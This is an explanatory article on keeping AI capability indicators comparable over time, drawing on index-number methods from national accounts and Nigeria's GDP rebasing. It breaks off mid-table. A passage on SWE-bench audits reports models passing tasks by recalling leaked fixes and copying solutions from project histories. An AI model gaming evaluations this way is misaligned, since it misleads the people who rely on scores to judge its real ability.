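# Keeping long-running AI progress indicators comparable as AI methods change

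## What AI progress indicators measure and how they stop being comparable

An AI progress indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly to track something they cannot observe directly, most often the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers, governments and investors use such indicators to judge how fast the technology is moving and where it may stand in a few years. These forecasts need long series of measurements, but AI systems change so much that old measures stop fitting them. An image classifier from 2012 and an AI system from 2026 that works through a software project have hardly any tasks in common. Economists face the same problem when they track the prices of products that change over time.

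### Five kinds of indicator

The most familiar kind of indicator is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks these scores in its annual AI Index. The benchmark chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 2012 to 2025, with tests ranging from ImageNet, which involves classifying images, to OSWorld, which involves operating a computer. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the AI Index team expresses each year's best score as a percentage of an established human score. On this scale, 100% means parity with people, which readers can easily mistake for a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, yet the same report gives two leading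 models of late 2025 raw scores of about 76% and 77%, so there was still room to improve.

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has maintained its Intelligence Index since January 2024. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version is a weighted average of nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the difficulty of each benchmark is estimated using models that were tested on several of them, so a good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than a good result on an easy one.

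Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, measures an input to AI and does not directly measure the output. The main public record is Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models from 1950 to the present. When developers publish no figure, Epoch AI's staff estimate one from the hardware and training time or from the model's design and data, and grade the estimate by confidence. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30.

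Price series track what users pay. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and Epoch AI tracks the price per token of models that perform equally well on benchmarks. That price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Finally, adoption figures count users. The AI Index also reports these, and its 2026 edition puts adoption among organizations at 88%. They usually come from surveys, where new wording alone can change the result, as happened when the US Census Bureau changed its question on AI use.

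The five kinds of indicator are less independent than they look, because defects in benchmarks can also affect price and compute series. Tracking the price of a constant level of performance requires measuring performance first. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, found no single benchmark fit for this purpose, since none covered every model and some became saturated and were retired during the study period. It instead estimated one capability number per model from all the scores together. Stanford HAI notes that Epoch AI can infer a model's training compute from its benchmark performance when it lacks data on both hardware and model design.

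### The paradigms these trackers have crossed

A paradigm here means the dominant way of building and using AI systems in a period. During most of the 2010s, developers trained each system for a single task, such as sorting photographs or answering questions about a passage of text, and each task had its own test. Large pretrained language models displaced this approach around 2020. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text and then apply it to almost any task a user can put into words. Broad tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, therefore became the natural thing to track.

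Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The line between these and earlier models is blurred, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within the same few months, developers used more computation for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after pretraining, and had models write out their reasoning. A change in an indicator's trend at that time therefore has at least three possible causes.

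Agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, became prominent in 2025. On OSWorld, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also shifted toward agentic work. The company added two agentic tests in September 2025 and removed MMLU-Pro, a harder, multiple-choice descendant of MMLU, in January 2026. By November 2026, one of the largest weights went to a test built from multi-week business projects, in which an agent may take up to 500 turns on a task. All nine tests in the November version entered the index in January 2026 or later, so a score from 2025 and a score from late 2026 share no tests, although both carry the same index name. Statisticians call a jump caused by a change in measurement a break in series, and an index that replaces its tests this quickly is prone to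 such breaks.

### Obsolescence, saturation and change of meaning

Even where the keeper of a series changes nothing, the series can fail in one of three ways.

An indicator becomes obsolete when its data are no longer available or no one maintains it. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, was long a convenient measure of scale, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose it for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported counts have therefore stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising. Someone who saw only the parameter chart would mistake missing data for a plateau. Trackers also shut down, as Papers With Code, a site with some 1,500 leaderboards for over 1,000 tasks, did in July 2025 (Coursera, *Papers With Code*). Its old data remain public, and a new version of the site,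 described in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), has since appeared.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key can put that ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. According to the curves in its *Methodology*, a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and a model at 150 about 72%. Extending the same curve gives about 95% at 160 and 99% at 170. A ten-point gain in ECI therefore raises the score by 47 percentage points in the middle of the test but only about 4 near the top. On WeirdML, a coding test with a flatter curve, the step from 160 to 170 still adds about 11 percentage points, but the test is worse at separating similar models in the middle range.

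A change in what an indicator means is harder to notice, because the data are still collected in the same way. Price per token is the clearest example. When models gave short answers, it was a fair guide to the cost of an answer. Reasoning models can have a lower price per token and still cost more overall, because they generate many more tokens, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) found when it compared prices for whole benchmarks. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens per answer grows tenfold, the indicator falls by 50% but the user's bill rises fivefold. Chip comparisons have had a similar problem. Analysts used to compare chips by arithmetic speed alone, but running agents also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI therefore introduced an index of inference capacity, the capacity to run trained models. Epoch AI's *Our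 latest work* puts growth in capacity for agents at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

Saturation is visible in an indicator's data because the curve flattens at a known limit. A change in what the indicator measures can be detected only with information from outside the series, such as how many tokens a typical answer now takes.

### Order, size of gap and speed

Readers may use a series to judge which system is better, how large the gap between systems is, and how fast it is changing. Each judgment requires more of the scale than the one before. Perrier (2025) explains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that numbers measure a property when relations among the numbers correspond to relations among the things measured. For example, "greater than or equal to" among scores can correspond to "at least as capable as" among AI systems. Ranking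 systems requires only this correspondence. Judging the size of a gap or the speed of change requires more, and it is doubtful whether AI scores meet those further requirements.

An *ordinal* scale is enough to rank systems. It may stretch or squeeze the distances between them in any way, provided that the better system always gets the higher number. Benchmarks usually meet this condition, but not always. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a pattern on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems graded by difficulty. Model A solves about 40% of the problems in the lower tiers and 20% of those in the top tier, while Model B solves 60% and 5%. On a simple weighted average, B scores higher if the top tier carries less than about 57% of the weight, and A scores higher if it carries more, but nothing in mathematics determines the right weight. Compute estimates can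 also fail to establish order because they are imprecise. Two "Likely" figures a factor of 5 apart may well be in the wrong order, since each could be off by a factor of 10.

Comparing the sizes of gaps between scores requires an *interval* scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Test scores are not automatically on such a scale. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) gives the example of someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test where a friend gets 4. That person is probably better at maths, but hardly "50% better". Vaintrob adds that a jump of 20 percentage points on a 300-problem test could reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone does not show which.

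Epoch AI designed the ECI so that equal gains would be comparable across the scale. According to its *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that these steps are equal because of the curve the method assumes between capability and score, and that other curves could fit the data just as well. He grants that the choice of curve would mainly affect the fine detail. He has more serious doubts about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

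Saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. The ECI is not presented as a ratio scale. Its maintainers set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, so the ratio between two scores is not meaningful. Training compute, prices and adoption rates do have true zeros, so one model can use ten times the training compute of another, but this does not imply that it is ten times as capable. Lewis compares this to football, where running speed has a ratio scale and faster players tend to be better, but doubling a player's speed would not double their footballing ability.

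Speed is the most demanding of the three. A rate of progress is the size of a gap divided by time, and a claim that progress has accelerated compares steps at different parts of the scale, often measured years apart with different tests. Any uneven stretching of the scale will look like a change of pace. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. The time horizon, published by the evaluation organization METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. On that rule of thumb, 14 points a year is almost three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase every year, so progress that is linear in ECI points is exponential in time horizon.

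Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If minutes are the proper unit of capability, this one version change was a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but if doublings are, it was a step of about 1.3 doublings, large but unremarkable beside the many that came before. The right unit depends on what a minute of task length is worth, which cannot be determined from the time-horizon data.

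The disagreement matters because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes detecting sudden accelerations as one of the main uses of its method. Epoch AI's 2026 study looked for an acceleration in each of four series. In three of them (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as their predecessors. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, tests a setting that recent training has neglected. It adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models.

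Lewis interprets the same pattern differently. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things reasoning models do best, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The common scale may have shifted towards the new models' strengths, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the change in tests. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive". A straight trend on WeirdML, a single test whose composition does not change over the period, would be expected under both his explanation and Epoch AI's, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

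## How economic statistics join old and new series

Economic statisticians have dealt with breaks in series for much longer than the people who maintain AI indexes. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. In money terms, it can grow because of higher output, higher prices or both. Real GDP is meant to isolate the growth in output. To calculate it, statisticians must combine goods as different as computers and bread, and the result depends on how much weight they give each good and how often they revise the weights.

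### Why fixed weights go wrong

A traditional price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket, made up of the quantities that people bought in one year. The quantity indexes behind real GDP hold prices fixed instead, with every year's output valued at the prices of one base year. Both kinds of index work well close to the year whose quantities or prices they use, and get worse as prices and buying habits change.

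*Chain-weighting*, a December 1995 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Steindel, uses a widget factory to illustrate the problem with measuring output at old prices. In 1987 a computer costs more than a widget, but by 1995 the two sell for the same price and need the same materials and labor. If the owner then switches the factory from widgets to computers, the value of its output at 1995 prices does not change, but a statistician still using 1987 prices will record a rise in real GDP.

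Such errors tend to run in one direction. People buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so the goods whose quantities grow fastest are usually those with falling prices. An old base year values these goods at their old, high prices and so overstates growth. Economists call this substitution bias. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) measured it for the United States by calculating growth in 1998 from the same output data with four different base years. Growth was 4.5% with 1995 prices, 6.5% with 1990 prices, 18.8% with 1980 prices and 37.4% with 1970 prices. Whelan notes that these figures understate the effect because he used broader categories of goods than official statisticians do.

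For years before the base year, fixed prices understate growth instead. Computers were expensive in the 1960s, but a later base year values them at a low price, so early growth in computer output adds little to measured growth. Landefeld and Parker, in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, add that a single set of prices tends to make past recessions and recoveries look milder.

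### Three formulas and one example

Suppose an economy produces only computers and bread. In year 1 it buys 10 computers at 100 each and 1,000 loaves at 1 each. In year 2 it buys 40 computers at 25 each and again 1,000 loaves at 1 each. Total spending is 2,000 in both years, so only the split between prices and quantities has changed.

Write p for the price of a good, q for its quantity, a subscript for the year and Σ for the sum over all goods. The three standard quantity indexes from year 1 to year 2 are then:

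- Laspeyres, which uses the old prices: L = Σp₁q₂ / Σp₁q₁
- Paasche, which uses the new prices: P = Σp₂q₂ / Σp₂q₁
- Fisher, the geometric mean of the two: F = √(L × P)

At year-1 prices, year 2's output is worth 40 × 100 + 1,000 × 1 = 5,000 and year 1's is worth 2,000, so the Laspeyres index L is 2.5. At year-2 prices, year 2's output is worth 2,000 and year 1's is worth 10 × 25 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,250, so the Paasche index P is 1.6. The Fisher index is √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2.0. The three formulas therefore give economic growth of 150%, 60% and 100%.

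The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a chapter drafted for the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts, treats the earlier and later periods' prices as equally justifiable when the aim is only to compare two periods. It favors the Fisher index because that index is a compromise that treats both periods equally, and because it passes two consistency tests that the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes fail.

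The time reversal test requires the index from year 2 back to year 1 to be the reciprocal of the index from year 1 to year 2. The Laspeyres index fails this test in the example, because the backward index is 1,250 / 2,000 = 0.625, whose reciprocal is 1.6, and the forward index is 2.5. The Fisher index passes, because its backward value of 0.5 is the reciprocal of its forward value of 2.0. The factor reversal test requires the price index multiplied by the quantity index to equal the change in spending, which here is a factor of 1.0. The Fisher indexes pass this test too, since 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The Laspeyres indexes give 0.625 × 2.5, or about 1.56, so a statistician who used them would calculate a 56% rise in spending when spending had not changed.

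The gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes depends on how people respond to prices. Buyers purchase more of a good as its price falls, which makes Laspeyres larger. Producers who can choose what to make may instead shift towards goods whose prices are rising, which makes Paasche larger.

### Chain-linking and its costs

Even with a better formula for comparing two years, statisticians still need a way to compare years that are far apart. Chain-linking divides a long comparison into short ones. The statistician calculates an index from year 1 to year 2 using prices from those two years, does the same for years 2 and 3, and multiplies the results. Each short index is called a link, and no link uses prices from a distant year.

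In the example's third year, 160 computers sell at 6.25 each and 1,000 loaves at 1 each. The Fisher link from year 2 to year 3 is again 2.0, so the chained index from year 1 to year 3 is 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.0.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers bought, and price | 10 at 100 | 40 at 25 | 160 at 6.25 |
| Loaves bought, and price | 1,000 at 1 | 1,000 at 1 | 1,000 at 1 |
| Output index at fixed year-1 prices | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
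| Chained Fisher index | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Chained total, in year-1 money | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Computers alone, in year-1 money | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Loaves alone, in year-1 money | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Chaining also makes the choice of formula less important. A direct comparison of years 1 and 3 gives 8.5 by Laspeyres and about 1.9 by Paasche, while chains of two links give 6.25 and 2.56. According to the United Nations chapter, the gap should narrow in this way wherever prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, as they generally do under technological progress. Chaining also helps when products appear and disappear, because an index can only compare a product with itself, and adjacent periods almost always have the most products in common.

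The last three rows of the table show the first drawback of chaining. In year 3 the chained total is 8,000, but computers come to 16,000 and loaves to 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the total grew by a factor of 4 and computers by a factor of 16, so scaling both from their year-1 values makes a part larger than the whole. According to the United Nations chapter, a single link is enough to destroy additivity, and the discrepancy generally grows with distance from the year in which the parts add up.

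Users of the data easily make the mistake of subtracting one chained series from another. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real US GDP cuts growth in 1996–98 from 3.8% to 2.1% a year, which greatly overstates the role of computers. A valid method combines growth rates rather than levels, weighting each component by its average share of actual spending in the two periods. If computers and bread each account for half of spending in every year, and computer output rises fourfold while bread output stays the same, total output grows by a factor of 4^½ × 1^½ = 2, the same as the Fisher link. The International Monetary Fund's manual on quarterly accounts advises compilers not to remove the discrepancy between the total and the sum of its components, because doing so would distort the movement of at least one series.

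The second drawback is drift, in which the chained index gradually departs from a direct comparison of its end points. It arises when prices swing back and forth. Suppose that in year 3 the economy returns exactly to its year-1 state, with 10 computers at 100 and 1,000 loaves at 1. A direct index of output is then 1.0, but the chained Laspeyres index is 2.5 × 0.625, or about 1.56. Each further round trip would multiply the error by 1.56 again, without any growth. The chained Fisher index is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, so it does not drift here, though it can on less regular paths.

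More frequent linking is not always better. Quarterly prices contain seasonal swings that reverse within the year, and the United Nations chapter rules out chaining seasonal data without adjusting them first. Both the chapter and the IMF recommend annual links. The IMF also advises countries that chain quarterly Fisher indexes to check them for drift against the annual indexes before forcing the two to agree. Fisher indexes need the current period's spending data, which arrive late, so the international rules recommend them but also allow chained Laspeyres indexes.

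### Computers and the American switch of 1996

The United States used fixed base-year prices in its national accounts from about the time of the Second World War until 1996, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, switched to annual Fisher links. BEA labeled the new series "chained (1992) dollars". According to BEA (1996), a figure in these units is the chained quantity index multiplied by the actual dollar value for 1992 and divided by 100. Real and actual dollars are therefore equal in 1992, but that year's prices are not used as weights for the whole series.

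The agency had to make the change because of computers. In the mid-1980s it had begun to adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and the adjusted prices were falling fast. According to Steindel, they fell by an average of 11.0% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending on office and computing equipment grew by 20.9% a year. Because the base year was fixed, the weight given to the fastest-growing part of the economy became more out of date every year. Landefeld and Parker recall that food and energy prices had already caused some trouble, but the bias had been small enough to ignore.

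The agency usually dealt with this by moving the base year forward every five years or so, from 1972 to 1982 and then to 1987. Each move lowered the recent growth figures, and the shift from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered growth in 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. It also recalculated the whole history at the latest prices, which made the figures for the distant past less accurate. Whelan estimates that under the old system the next routine update would have lowered growth in recent years by more than two percentage points.

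Some economists objected to the switch because it would lower published growth and productivity at a time when they believed high technology was producing a spurt in both. Steindel answered that simply moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered recent growth, and that a preference for higher numbers was no reason to keep 1987 prices. His argument is convincing on the choice of weights. It does not settle the same critics' other complaint, that statisticians were overstating inflation within individual industries and so missing growth there, which no index formula can correct.

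The effect on growth estimates for earlier decades was larger and in the opposite direction. When BEA extended its revision back to 1929, estimated real growth for 1929–58 rose from 2.8% to 3.4% a year, which the agency attributed largely to the chained measures. Compounded over 29 years, the higher rate puts 1958 output, relative to 1929, about 18% above the level the old rate implied. With chaining, changing the base year no longer causes such revisions, although better source data still alter the figures.

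### The overlap splice

Chain-linking is a repeated use of a simpler operation, the splice, which joins any two series that share at least one period. Let T be a period that both methods cover. The link factor is the old value divided by the new value in that period:

k = old(T) / new(T)

From T onwards, the joined series is the new series times the link factor:

joined(t) = new(t) × k

Suppose the old index stands at 150 in the overlap year and the new one at 100. Then k, the ratio of the old index to the new, is 1.5, and if the new index reaches 110 a year later, the joined series goes from 150 to 165. A statistician who prefers to keep the new figures as published can instead divide the old ones by k to extend the new series into the past.

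Extending a series backwards in this way estimates the unknown new-method value for an earlier year s as old(s) / k, which is correct only if the ratio of old to new was the same in year s as in year T. Suppose the old method gives 80 in year s and 100 in year T, and the new method also counts a previously uncounted activity worth 50 in both years. The true new-method values are 130 and 150, a rise of about 15%. The link factor k is 100/150, so the splice gives 120 for year s and a rise of 25%.

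If the old and new series overlap for only one period, they give a single ratio, which is not enough to test the assumption that the ratio is stable. An overlap of several periods can show whether it is stable, but only for the years covered. Multiplying by a link factor also requires a scale with a true zero, which GDP has and an AI index such as the ECI does not.

The choice of overlap can matter even when both series are sound. Statisticians who attach quarterly figures to annual links may use either a whole year or a single quarter as the overlap. The United Nations chapter finds that a one-quarter overlap gives the smoothest join, whereas a full-year overlap often leaves a small step between the fourth quarter and the first quarter of the next year. With a full-year overlap, however, the quarters add up to the annual figure.

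### Reference year, weights and definition

People use the word "rebasing" for three different operations, and the IMF warns that even specialists mix up the terms. The simplest is a change of reference year, the year in which the index equals 100. The statistician divides every value by the index's level in the new reference year and multiplies by 100. This changes the levels but not the growth rates, so no splice is needed.

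A change of weights alters the growth rates themselves, because new prices give the same quantities a different importance. A splice handles this well. The IMF advises against recalculating the distant past with new weights, because today's prices do not suit the economy of, say, 1960. Joining old growth rates, calculated with the weights of their own time, to new growth rates with new weights gives a better long series. The old and new series need not move in proportion, because the splice is not meant to reproduce what the new weights would have shown for the past. The drawback is that the components of the joined series no longer add up to its total.

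A change of definition alters which activities a statistic counts, how statisticians classify them and which sources they use. Splicing the old and new series can remove the visible jump between them, but it cannot show how large the newly counted part was in earlier years. The joined series is accurate only if that part grew at the same rate as the rest. Otherwise its growth rates are smooth but wrong, and readers are less likely to notice the problem than if the jump had remained. Correcting the series requires recalculating earlier years under the new definition, and the data for this may not exist.

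### Nigeria's missing 89%

On 6 April 2014 Nigeria's statistician-general, Yemi Kale, announced that the country was changing the base year for its GDP from 1990 to 2010. *Measuring Better* (Kale, 2014) reported that the new GDP estimate for 2010 was 59.5% higher than the old one, and that the new forecast for 2013 was 89.22% higher than the old one, at 80.2 trillion naira compared with 42.4 trillion.

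The increase came from changes in what the statisticians counted and how, not from new price weights. These figures are in current prices, which value each year's output at that year's prices, so they contain no base-year prices to replace. The statisticians expanded their register of businesses from 83,733 establishments to 851,628 and the number of separate activities from 33 to 46, added entertainment and research, and covered the informal sector more fully. They also changed how they estimated oil and gas, which lowered that industry's contribution by 42.1%. Kale's *GDP Rebasing and Re-benchmarking* (2018) later distinguished the two operations in its title. Rebasing updates prices and weights, while re-benchmarking adds activities that the old accounts did not include.

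Jerven (2020), in *In April 2014, GDP in Nigeria Jumped 89%*, explains why changes in base year and coverage tend to come together. In countries with little data, the base year is the year for which statisticians have a full set of surveys. It fixes the sources and stand-in indicators for all later years, so cement imports, for example, might represent the whole construction industry. An old base year therefore means old coverage. But the age of the base year is a poor guide to how much GDP changes when it is replaced. Kale's list of other countries includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where replacing a five-year-old base year raised measured GDP by 66.4%, and Guatemala, where replacing a 43-year-old one lowered it by 10.7%.

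The new and old Nigerian estimates overlap for four years, so comparing them tests whether they moved in proportion. The table gives the new estimate divided by the old one, which is the reciprocal of the link factor.

| New estimate ÷ old estimate | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Industry | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Services | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
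| Total GDP | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 1.89 |

The total fails the test. In current prices, the old method shows growth of about 25% from 2010 to 2013 and the new one about 48%. Extending the new series back to 1990 would therefore give levels some 19% higher if the series were linked at 2013 rather than 2010. Industry accounts for much of the instability. For services, the ratio stayed almost constant at 3.4 over the four years, but that does not show that it was also 3.4 in the 1990s. Kale added retail trade and entertainment because they had grown so much since 1990, which suggests that the uncounted share of services was smaller in 1990.

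The World Bank, whose database many researchers use to study long-run growth, had to decide where in Nigeria's GDP series to record the extra output. Jerven lists two options it could have chosen. It could have placed the entire jump in 2014, or used a pure splice, which keeps every old growth rate and raises the level all the way back to 1960. Its staff instead placed the jump in 2004, which raised that year's recorded growth rate from 4–5% to 34%. The apparent Nigerian boom in 2004 is a result of that decision.

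Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics warned in *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* (2014) that comparing growth rates from before and after the rebasing was likely to mislead. For instance, the new classification moved some firms that process farm produce from agriculture to manufacturing, so slower growth in agriculture could reflect that move. The bureau planned to recalculate the earlier years under the new definitions, but described this as very demanding because some activities had since split or merged and others had not existed in those years. Few countries recalculate long periods in this way.

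More frequent updates make the breaks smaller, and the UN Statistical Commission recommends one every five years. Nigeria's next update, published in 2025, moved the base year from 2010 to 2019. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, the update raised GDP by 41.7% for 2019 and by 35.4% for 2024. The ratio of new to old GDP therefore fell by about 4% in five years, whereas the ratio to the 1990-based series had risen by 19% in three years, so a splice across the newer break would distort growth much less. The consumer price index was also updated in 2025, with a larger basket and 2024 as its base, and measured inflation dropped from 34.8% in December 2024 to 24.48% in January 2025, according to Africa Check's *Nigeria rebases its economy again* (2025).

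## Why benchmark scores run out, and what happens when the tests are replaced

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, and it usually stops being useful well before that, whereas a GDP series can continue indefinitely because a country's output has no fixed upper limit. Benchmark maintainers therefore replace AI benchmarks much more often than statistical offices change a base year, and each time they must decide whether and how to connect the old scores to the new ones.

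### How a test loses its hard questions

Every test mixes easy and hard questions, and models master the easy ones first. Once all the leading models answer a question correctly, it no longer helps to tell them apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this as erosion from the easy end of the test. The test stays the same length, but fewer and fewer of its questions distinguish the best models.

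Suppose a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one on a 500-question test. If the old model got 50% right, the new one gets 75%, or 125 more correct answers. If the old model got 96% right, the new one gets 98%, or 10 more. The first gap is more than eight times its standard error, the typical amount chance alone would shift it. The second is less than twice its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. To detect the second improvement as clearly as the first, the test would need about 10,000 questions.

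*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, it calls the benchmark stagnant, and a new generation of models may spread the scores out again. Some of the professional tests that Stanford HAI tracks may be stagnant. In tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models score between 60% and 90%, and as little as 3 percentage points separates the top 15.

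Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the authors adjust for test size. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. On a 500-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, this gives a saturation index of 0.91, which they class as very high. Counting all 500 questions gives 0.11, which they class as low. When they counted every question across their sample, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. Their evidence about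 which benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore stronger than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

The two best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its size. Size has an effect partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

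### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified shows two other ways a score can lose its meaning. OpenAI published this software engineering test in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had tried to remove faulty problems by having three engineers review each of the 1,699 candidates from an earlier version before choosing the 500.

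In the six months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To learn whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests accepted only one implementation and rejected other correct fixes. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

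That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have 13 or 14 sound problems left to solve.

Some models passed problems that should have been almost impossible, because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had introduced it around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. This leakage of test material into training data is called contamination.

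Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a rising score may reflect better memory of the answers. Nobody can correct the old scores for this, because OpenAI published examples of contamination but no estimate of how many points it added. The audit also covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it could not find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI had a commercial interest too, since the 80.9% score belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, made by its competitor Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. But Epoch AI, another evaluator, also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems, and it made major changes to its testing software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that change may not be comparable.

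OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to the new test, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would give a clearer signal. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its automated review counted 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

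The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's two counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed, and some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The share of broken tasks therefore does not show the highest score a model can reach on a test.

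### The Artificial Analysis index, version by version

The maker of a composite index can replace tests that are no longer useful one at a time and keep publishing under the same name. Artificial Analysis has done this with its Intelligence Index since January 2024. Versions 1.0 to 1.3 lasted until February 2025, and version 2.0 until August 2025. Version 2.1, which lasted one day, replaced the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with the 2025 problems. It also dropped another mathematics test and added IFBench, a test of following instructions. Version 2.2 added a test of reasoning over long documents.

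Version 3.0, released in September 2025, combined ten tests, which Artificial Analysis (2025) lists in its report for that quarter. The company's version history records what happened to each test.

| Test in version 3.0 | What it covers | Left the index | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | v4.0, January 2026 | None |
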